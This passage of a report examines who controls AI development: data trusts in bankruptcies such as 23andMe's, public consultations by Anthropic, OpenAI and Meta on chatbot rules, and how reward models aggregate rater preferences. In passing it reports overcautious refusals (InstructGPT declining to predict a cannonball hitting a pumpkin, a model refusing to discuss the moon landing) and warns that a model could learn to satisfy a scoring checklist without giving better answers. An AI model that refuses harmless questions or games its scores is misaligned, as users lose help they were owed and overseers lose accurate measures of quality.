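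So far, there is much more evidence that data trusts and cooperatives lack power than that their managers have captured them. There is no good evidence that managers betrayed their members, but many of these organisations had no data that a developer badly needed and no way to make companies hand any over. The absence of known betrayals is also weak evidence that their rules work, since nobody has much reason to bribe the managers of a cooperative with 1,000 members. Stronger rights would make capture more rewarding. The UK government warns that a few large intermediaries could shape how people use their rights, and that people could face pressure to sign those rights over. AI agents that send requests automatically could make such an intermediary grow very quickly.

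### When the company holding the data fails

The benefits of a trust are clearest when a business goes bankrupt. Creditors can normally claim what a bankrupt company owns, but not what it holds on trust for somebody else. If a trustee fails, a court can appoint another to carry on under the same terms. Customers of an ordinary company have only its privacy policy, which often allows it to transfer their data along with the business.

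The DNA testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with genetic data from about 15 million customers. It had disclosed in its privacy policy that it might sell their information in a bankruptcy. More than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling the data without each customer's consent, and about 1.9 million customers asked it to delete theirs. In June, a judge approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, which promised to keep the existing privacy policies and let people delete their data. The price was about $20 per customer, though it also covered the rest of the business. The customers received none of it for their data and had no vote on the buyer.

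23andMe customers could at least delete their accounts, but that protected only those who heard the news and acted. Deletion also did not retrieve data that 23andMe had already shared with researchers. A customer's DNA also reveals information about relatives who had no account to delete.

Character.AI, which runs chatbots that people use as companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Its users' chats are personal and could be valuable for training AI. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to selling them, TechSpot reported. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. User data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

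In both cases, public officials argued for the users because nobody else had a duty to. A trust would have given users a representative before the bankruptcy, but only if it controlled the data or had an enforceable right to withdraw it. A trustee with only members' access rights could not have stopped the company from selling its own copy. The EU's Data Governance Act addresses part of this problem by requiring an intermediary that stores people's data to have arrangements that let those people exercise their rights over it if the intermediary becomes insolvent. If registration becomes voluntary, intermediaries that choose not to register may escape that duty.

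## Public consultations on how AI models should behave

Licences, union contracts and data trusts mostly concern what AI developers may use and what they pay for it. People who want a say over how the finished model behaves have fewer channels, and developers run the best-known ones. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked roughly a thousand or more people how a chatbot should act. Using the views of the public or of affected groups to decide how an AI model should behave is called participatory alignment.

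A consultation of this kind involves six decisions: who takes part, what the organisers ask, how they combine the answers, who turns the answers into rules, whether those rules reach a model that customers use, and who checks the result. Whoever controls a late decision can undo the earlier ones, for example by never training a model on the winning rules. The early decisions also matter, because participants cannot choose an option that nobody shows them.

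### From 1,127 statements to 95 ideas

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Staff write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and Anthropic uses those choices for further training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether members of the public could supply the principles instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment step by step. Five of the seven authors worked at Anthropic and two at the Collective Intelligence Project, so the people who ran the process also evaluated it.

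A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its tools did not track. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But that figure suggests the filter excluded a large minority of adults, who will be affected by AI too.

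Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the participants' task as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, the voting tool that later helped the British choirs set their licence terms. Each person voted on at least 30 short statements, if that many were available, and could then add their own. To start the voting, the researchers wrote 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

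Letting participants write statements was the most open part of the process, but the researchers decided which ones counted. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that a new constitution could not give a chatbot that ability. This was true of the model they were training, but whether an AI should report crimes is also a question of values, and it has become a practical one now that AI agents can send emails.

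To combine the votes, the software divided participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to 1,094, and the paper does not explain the difference from 1,002.) It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only 70% of the smaller group does, the statement scores 0.70, even with the support of 89% of all participants. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would get into the constitution, although the second is more popular overall.

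*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, cautions that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than majority rule, because a determined minority can block a statement, but it protects only minorities that the software detects from their votes. A religious minority whose members were spread across both groups would get no protection. The researchers chose not to analyse votes by demographic group, partly for privacy.

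The scores were also reported to three decimal places but were less precise than that. The 275 statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each, and roughly 49 of those would have come from the smaller group. If 85% of the larger group agreed with a statement, five people in the smaller group could move its score by almost 0.09 by changing their votes.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This was meant to keep the two constitutions comparable and reduce the risk that training would fail. The researchers then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". All the ideas that qualified counted equally, however strongly participants felt about them.

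### What the public's principles changed

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized objectivity more, as well as making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and paid raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution. Its lead of 22 Elo points means that raters would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information,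 with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

On questions from American opinion surveys, the public's model gave answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to take sides, as participants had wanted. A model can therefore follow people's rules without reproducing their opinions, but it would fail a test that measures only how closely its answers match the public's.

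None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. The researchers found encouraging examples, such as the public's model explaining the evidence for the moon landing when the other model refused to answer. But *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle. The constitution also gave no guidance on conflicts between principles, so the model had to work out the trade-offs.

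The public helped to write a complete constitution in 2023, but there is no sign that Anthropic ever offered the model based on it to customers. Anthropic is known to have used only one of its principles in a product. In the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company wrote that it had added a principle from this research that encourages respect for disability rights. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff. It said that it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, but it did not describe a new public vote.

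### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI has tried several ways of getting public input on how its models should behave. In 2023, it gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic methods. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and blockchains, those experiments ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and difficulty combining views on polarising issues. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that by February 2025, pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

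OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more ambitious attempt that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 prompts on contested subjects and explained the rankings. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own.

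Ranking examples is easier than judging abstract principles, and it reveals disagreements that a phrase like "be fair" can hide. But OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers. Participants could say what they wanted from an answer but, unlike Anthropic's participants, could not raise a subject the company had left out.

To compare people's preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI had an AI model use the document to rank the same answers. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, as it did in a later study, random rankings would have agreed half the time, which makes the 80% less impressive. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the Model Spec. Most of the disagreements concerned political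 content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model judged whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, a researcher could not read the responses of a million people. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so it cannot be sure the wording matched what they meant.

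OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one of the adopted changes. The Model Spec already allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit people's characteristics to manipulate them. The new wording allows content for a broad audience on any political subject, including a specific politician, party or campaign. A user could therefore ask for a speech against a named senator if it was aimed at voters in general.

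Many participants also wanted the model to write political messages tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI postponed a decision because it needed more research and product work to offer it safely. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of the three outcomes.

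The adopted change made explicit something that the Model Spec already allowed in general terms. OpenAI kept its own policy on the two proposals that would have permitted something new. It had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to rules with more authority, especially those that users and developers cannot override, so participants had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI published its reasons and released the survey data for others to examine, so this does not show that it ignored participants. But adopting a proposal that a company already agrees with is little evidence that the company is willing to share power.

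### Who could stop erotica in ChatGPT

Events after the survey are a better test of who decides. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that he defended the decision against heavy criticism. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority reported in *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) that the company said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first.

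Shelving the feature may well have been the right decision, since the survey asked people to judge individual answers without weighing children's safety or the danger that users would become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. But public support was not enough to get the feature released, while objections from staff, advisers and investors helped stop it. Those groups can resign, withhold their endorsement or refuse to invest, and the survey participants had no comparable way to pressure the company.

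### A second round, as a research tool

OpenAI returned to the survey data in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) built a scoring guide for each prompt from the criteria that participants had rated or written. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained after unclear and irrelevant entries were removed. One version of the dataset keeps all of them, including those that conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are meant to be compatible.

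The shorter version shows how hard it is to make one rule out of many opinions. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The criteria for a good answer include keeping a neutral tone without personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These two criteria are hard to satisfy together, and the second may contradict the beliefs the parent wants to explain. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

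They then tested the guides on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking much better, on about 75% of pairs. This difference matters for any model trained to satisfy an average.

The researchers present the dataset mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and they stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's. They also warn against treating a high score as a goal, since a model could learn to satisfy a checklist without giving better answers. These precautions are sensible, but they also mean the second round did not commit OpenAI to changing anything.

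According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Proposals also come from public feedback, internal problems, new products and changes in safety policy, and OpenAI says many changes have come from public feedback. The company admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind new wording, and it has published test scenarios to measure the gap. Outsiders can use these to check whether a model follows the Model Spec, but not whether the Model Spec reflects what the public asked for.

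### Meta's forums

Meta did more to help participants form a considered opinion. In October 2023, it sponsored a Community Forum on how chatbots should deal with users. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, designed and ran the forum with Stanford University. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024), 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part.

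The forum used Deliberative Polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a sample of the public, then give participants balanced briefing material and let them discuss it in small groups and question experts. They then survey the same people again. Any change between the two surveys suggests how public opinion might shift if people had time to study the subject. This is an advantage over asking people to rank answers alone at a computer. However, whoever writes the briefing material and chooses the experts can influence the result.

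In October 2024, Meta and Stanford held another forum, on AI agents that act for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants discussed how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". Asking how agents should do this assumes that they should, which suits Meta because it sells personalised advertising.

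It is much harder to find out what Meta did with the answers. Broxmeyer (2024), Meta's governance director, writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them too. Before the 2023 results came out, a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the commitment was "very real", but that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its system. The Behavioural Insights Team, which has an interest in selling more forums, has found that they produce "concrete and actionable recommendations", but this does not show whether anyone acted on them.

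| Decision | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The researchers, through a survey company | OpenAI | Meta and its partners |
| What to ask | The researchers, then the participants | OpenAI | Meta and its partners |
| How to combine answers | Voting software, with a cut-off set by the researchers | OpenAI's researchers and AI models | Stanford's researchers |
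| Who writes the rules | The researchers | OpenAI | Meta |
| Whether rules reach a product | Anthropic, which reported using one principle | OpenAI, which adopted some changes | Meta, with unknown effect |
| Who checks the result | Anthropic and its partner | OpenAI | Unknown |

### Participation without power

Mona Sloane and colleagues anticipated this pattern in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), arguing that developers cannot fix an unjust system by adding a consultation. They warned of "participation-washing", in which a company takes people's time and ideas and gains a reputation for openness but keeps control. They also pointed out that many people already take part in AI by labelling data or correcting a system's mistakes, often without credit or pay. By this standard, a consultation should be judged by what participants can change and what they get in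 return.

Abeba Birhane and colleagues drew a related distinction in *Power to the People?* (2022) between using people to improve a system's performance and letting a community decide what it wants. One of their examples was the Māori organisation Te Hiku Media, which collected recordings of its language and kept control of them. A community with that control can stop a project by refusing to take part, whereas a developer that loses a survey participant can recruit another.

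*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence from inside the companies. The researchers interviewed nine people who worked at commercial AI labs and three outside experts. The interviewees thought public participation could make AI more beneficial, but described it as expensive and scattered across teams, and saw little incentive for companies to be open about it. The researchers concluded that the resulting projects gave participants no power to decide. Twelve interviews cannot represent an industry, and several of the consultations above came later. But the researchers recruited partly among people known to be interested in the subject, who would be more likely than their colleagues to have seen participation succeed.

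*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reaches a similar judgement three years later, that companies have explored these methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. This is a brief remark in a survey of another subject, and it is slightly too harsh, since Anthropic and OpenAI both changed some of their rules. But it is fair about who decides, because staff at all three companies could reject any result and no participant could appeal.

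These consultations lacked power more than they were captured, since the developers did not promise to follow the results. The Collective Intelligence Project comes closest to an intermediary that could be captured, because it helped collect the public's views and is not an AI developer. There is no evidence that it neglected the participants' interests, but it could not make Anthropic use the constitution.

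### Why developers keep the final word

Developers have serious reasons, above all safety, for not handing these decisions to a survey. A rule that looks harmless in each conversation can be dangerous when it applies to everyone. For example, a person who ranks one tailored political message sees only that message, while OpenAI has to consider what happens when a campaign sends millions. OpenAI's reviewers also considered whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended, which participants had no way to know.

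However, this problem comes partly from how OpenAI asked the question. It showed people isolated answers, then discounted some of their preferences because participants had not considered the wider effects. A forum like Meta's could present the evidence on political manipulation, explain what the model can and cannot detect, and ask again. If participants still wanted tailored messages, OpenAI would have to defend its refusal on the merits. The safety argument applies much less to questions such as how friendly a model should be or how many sides of an argument it should present.

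The law also limits what a public vote can settle. Participants cannot authorise a company to break the law, and the rules on defamation or sexual content differ between countries. One of the three goals of OpenAI's Model Spec is to keep the company's "license to operate". But on most contested questions, either answer is legal. For example, no law requires a chatbot to take a position on universal basic income or forbids it from doing so.

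Developers also need rules that fit together. OpenAI argues that nobody can keep all of a model's behaviours and their consequences in mind, which is why many specialists review each change. The 2023 constitution supports this point, because it combined popular statements without deciding which should take priority when they conflict. This is a good reason to have professional editors, but editing a text is different from having a veto over it. The editors could show participants the finished rules and ask whether they still agree. Anthropic and OpenAI did not do this, although it would have cost little compared with the original survey.

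The weakest reason is that the samples are unrepresentative. Participants in OpenAI's survey all read English, and Anthropic's all lived in one country. Size is not the main problem, since a random sample of 1,000 people measures opinion to within about three percentage points, and developers could fix much of the rest by recruiting more carefully and translating the material. In the meantime, the alternative is a decision by the company's own staff. They know more about the technology and can be held responsible for mistakes, which justifies giving them a large role, but they are a smaller group and far less typical of the people using the models, so bias in the samples is not a reason to prefer their decisions.

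## From people's ratings to a model's values

Even if a developer adopted every rule the public asked for, it would still have to train a model to follow them. Much of that training has relied on the choices of paid raters. Software turns these choices into scores, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. The software's settings affect whose preferences count and how much, so it is an intermediary even though it gains nothing from any particular result.

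### One preference's route to the model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it:

1. The researchers wrote instructions for the raters and answered their questions in a shared chat room.
2. They hired about 40 contractors through the companies Upwork and Scale AI, using a test that partly measured how often applicants agreed with the researchers.
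3. A rater read a prompt, usually from an OpenAI customer, and ranked between four and nine answers to it. Nine answers give 36 pairs to learn from.
4. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives an answer a higher score if raters are likely to prefer it.
5. They trained InstructGPT to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model.

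A rater who likes blunt answers may still rank a cautious one first because the instructions told raters to reward humility about what one can know. The reward model then learns to score caution highly, and InstructGPT learns to be cautious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed to such answers. If so, the raters passed on the researchers' preference rather than their own.

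The researchers acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the raters' preferences and their own, and did not claim that these were the right people to ask. The raters mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. The customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but to save money, the researchers had only one person label most comparisons. A second rater would have disagreed with roughly a quarter of those labels, but the data don't show those disagreements.

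New raters who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as the original raters did, so the result probably did not depend on a few people's tastes. But the new raters came from the same vendors, so this is weak evidence about everyone else. This was not capture, because the raters' job was to work out what a customer wanted, not to represent the public.

### What has changed since 2022

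Some developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, a method from 2023, trains the AI system directly on people's comparisons. This saves work but does not change how those comparisons are combined. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that the two methods are equivalent in its mathematical model.

Developers also use AI models as raters, as Anthropic does with its constitution. An AI rater can judge millions of pairs cheaply, and outsiders can criticise a published principle more easily than the habits of 40 contractors. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this only moves the problem from ratings to principles, because somebody must still combine people's principles and settle the conflicts between them.

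When an AI replaces a human rater, the process loses a person who could object to a bad guideline. The AI also brings preferences from its own training, which may have included human ratings, so the tastes of people who compared answers years ago could still influence new models.

### How a 60–40 split becomes 98%

Reward models usually rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then:

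P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a larger gap means a more lopsided vote.

Suppose 100 people compare two answers. Sixty of them gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while forty gain 10 from B and nothing from A. If everyone picks the answer that helps them more, A wins by 60 to 40. The formula fits this result when *a* − *b* = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. This calculation doesn't use the size of the forty people's gain.

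Training then maximises the score minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is the weight of the penalty, perfect training would give this result, which Halpern and colleagues write in slightly different notation:

share of A / share of B = (starting share of A / starting share of B) × e^((*a* − *b*)/λ)

With equal starting shares and a penalty weight of 0.1, the ratio of A to B is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives answer A about 98% of the time. People would get an average benefit of 4 if the model always gave B and 0.6 if it always gave A. With the trained model, they get about 0.66.

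This loss has two causes. The comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much they prefer it, so B looks like the worse answer. The small penalty then turns a modest majority into almost complete control. With a penalty weight of 1, the model would give A only 60% of the time, and the average benefit would be 1.96. Ouyang and colleagues had a sensible engineering reason for using the penalty, which was to keep InstructGPT from over-optimizing its scores. But the penalty weight also determines how much a minority gets, and no rater votes on it.

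At a weight of 1, the model behaves as if it picked a rater at random for each question and gave the answer that person would choose. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assuming that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features of the answers. A developer that hires twice as many raters from one country therefore gives that country twice as many votes, whether or not it means to.

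### How an extra answer can change the winner

Raters usually compare more than two answers, so the ranking also depends on which answers are included. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here is the average share of votes an answer wins against each of the others.

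Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a death in the family. Of 100 raters, 51 prefer a reply that mentions faith and 49 prefer a secular one. With only these two replies, the religious one wins. Now suppose the chatbot also writes a clumsier version of the secular reply, which everyone likes less than the original. The 51 still put the religious reply first, and the 49 put it last.

| Reply | Votes won against each of the others | Borda count |
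|---|---|---|
| Religious | 51% and 51% | 51% |
| Secular | 49% and 100% | 74.5% |
| Clumsy secular | 49% and 0% | 24.5% |

The secular reply now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider near-copies a particular problem for language models, which can express the same answer in many ways. They also report that many prominent systems first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule, even though it looks like data cleaning. The new rule counts how many contests an answer wins, and under it the religious reply would win again.

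Raters could also change the winner by lying. If the 51 claimed to prefer the clumsy secular reply to the good one, the good one's count would fall to 49% and the religious reply would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues find no such reason when raters choose consistently, but in their setting the model answers in proportion to the votes instead of favouring the winner.

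The Borda result assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models are less flexible, because the same internal settings produce every score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, because doing so lets it fit the other comparisons better.

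Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but is unavailable to the reward model, such as who the rater was. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the grants.

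Borda count ranks answers by average benefit in some cases, such as when people's tastes vary independently and in the same way for every answer. But if raters simply pick the answer they prefer, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

Hidden context also causes problems in real data. In one dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on all the ratings scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, while one trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so less than 4% of the time. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of the range. This cut the rate to 13% with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A developer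 can therefore detect some disagreements without knowing anything about the raters.

### How much benefit comparisons can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as "distortion". They divide the highest average benefit any model could provide by the average benefit of the model a training method produces, and take the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2 means people may get only half the average benefit they could have had.

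They assume that a person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in benefit multiplied by a number β. When β is high, people nearly always pick the answer that is better for them. When β is low, they often pick the other one, especially when the gap is small.

Such mistakes are useful because they can give a reward model information about how strongly people feel. In a rescaled version of the earlier example, the forty gain 1 from B, the sixty gain 0.1 from A, and β is 10. The forty almost always choose B, but the sixty choose A only 73% of the time. B now wins about 56% of the comparisons, as it should if the goal is the highest average benefit. Once β rises above about 16, the sixty choose so consistently that A wins again, so careful raters can give the reward model less of this information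 than careless ones do.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 5 when β is 10, so in the worst case people get a fifth of the possible benefit. Standard training with a reward model does worse. When β is large, its distortion can be at least about β, or twice the minimum, even with no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly judged answers that the starting model rarely gives, which leaves the scores inaccurate for the answers it does give.

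A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. But it cannot recover information missing from the comparisons. In the original example, where everyone always picks the answer they prefer, unrestricted Nash learning would give A every time.

These figures describe worst cases, not what today's users lose. They also depend on comparing benefits across people, which not everyone accepts. Somebody who thinks each person should have one vote, however strongly they feel, could defend answer A. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. However, a developer that prefers majority rule should choose it openly. Standard training does not reliably deliver it either, as the religious reply in the earlier example shows.

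One remedy is to collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person reveal enough about the different types of rater to pursue other goals, such as avoiding answers that benefit one group at another's expense.

Another approach is to give different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove that, with enough data, a model given its users' group memberships can match the best possible distortion guarantee for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

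However, somebody has to write the list of groups. This approach also suits personal tastes, such as coffee, better than rules that affect other people. For example, letting each campaign have the rule it prefers would not protect the voters who receive its targeted political messages, because they never chose the chatbot's settings.

### Whose preferences the datasets contain

Better formulas cannot help people whose preferences are missing from the data. To widen the pool of raters, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples designed to match the British and American populations. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on the dataset, the participants came from 75 countries and the two national samples had 300 people each. Participants described how they wanted AI to behave, wrote their own prompts, and rated answers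 from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This scale captures some of the strength of feeling that comparisons miss, though different people may use it differently. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, so researchers can see who disagrees with whom.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025), found that a wider pool of raters was not enough. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose between answers that the researchers had selected to express different values. Some answers reflected religion and tradition, while others reflected reason and social change, individual freedom, or economic and physical security.

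People disagreed widely within every country, so a separate model for each country would still leave many people unrepresented. The AI models' answers varied much less. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and individual freedom, a leaning that matched only 41% of participants' preferences. This figure depends on another AI model's judgement of which values an answer expressed, and it excludes cases where participants chose an ordinary AI answer over the selected ones. Newer models may also vary more. But the gap is large enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

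The lack of variety limits what developers can learn from raters. A grieving person who wants a religious reply cannot choose one if the model never writes it. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included one with traditional values. Even PRISM, with answers from 21 models, had too little variety for standard training methods to learn these preferences. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%.

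Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people compared the answers in each of more than 2,500 sets, so the dataset shows disagreements in a way that InstructGPT's data did not.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used choices by 2,387 of these raters to estimate who would gain from different training methods. Their estimates are rough, because they reduce each answer to 15 features, but they show that standard training would leave some raters worse off than if the model picked between answers at random. Setting a minimum benefit for every rater prevents this but lowers the average benefit. It would also make the developer decide openly how much anyone may lose.

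### AI that drafts a group's position

Language models can also help people put a shared view into words, instead of only choosing between finished answers. Google DeepMind researchers tested this with the Habermas Machine, which they presented in 2024. Members of a group first write their opinions on a question. One model drafts possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how strongly each member would support each draft. The members then criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it.

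*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that in British experiments, more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and that the statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's. That is a modest lead, but AI can mediate far more discussions than people can. Unlike in OpenAI's survey, participants can also object to the wording before it becomes final.

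The Habermas Machine works less well when people know little about the subject. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it does not inform participants and only looks for agreement among people who are already informed. Some critics also object to the search for agreement itself, since people may have good reasons to keep disagreeing. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that such a system could instead report what a group agrees on and what it still disputes. Such a report would be more useful for writing a chatbot's rules, where the disputed cases matter most.

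Generative social choice produces several statements, so that a large minority can have its own. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), a language model predicts how much each participant would agree with any new statement and writes statements that a particular group would support. An algorithm then picks a short list of statements and matches each person to one of them.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose 100 people share a list of five statements, one for every 20 people. If any 20 of them would all strongly support some statement, at least one of those 20 must get a statement they support just as strongly. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not only those participants proposed. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) found no other method of this kind with a proven guarantee of representation.

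The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since it doesn't cover a group of 19 and needs to satisfy only one person in a group of 20. It also depends on how well the language model predicts people's views, although Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the guarantee to imperfect predictions in a follow-up, also called *Generative Social Choice*. In a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented by five statements. But if two of the five statements conflict, the developer still has to decide which one the model follows.

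### AI that answers for people

AI mediators still need people to write, read and reply, and most people have little time for this. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. A developer could go further and survey simulated people instead of real ones.

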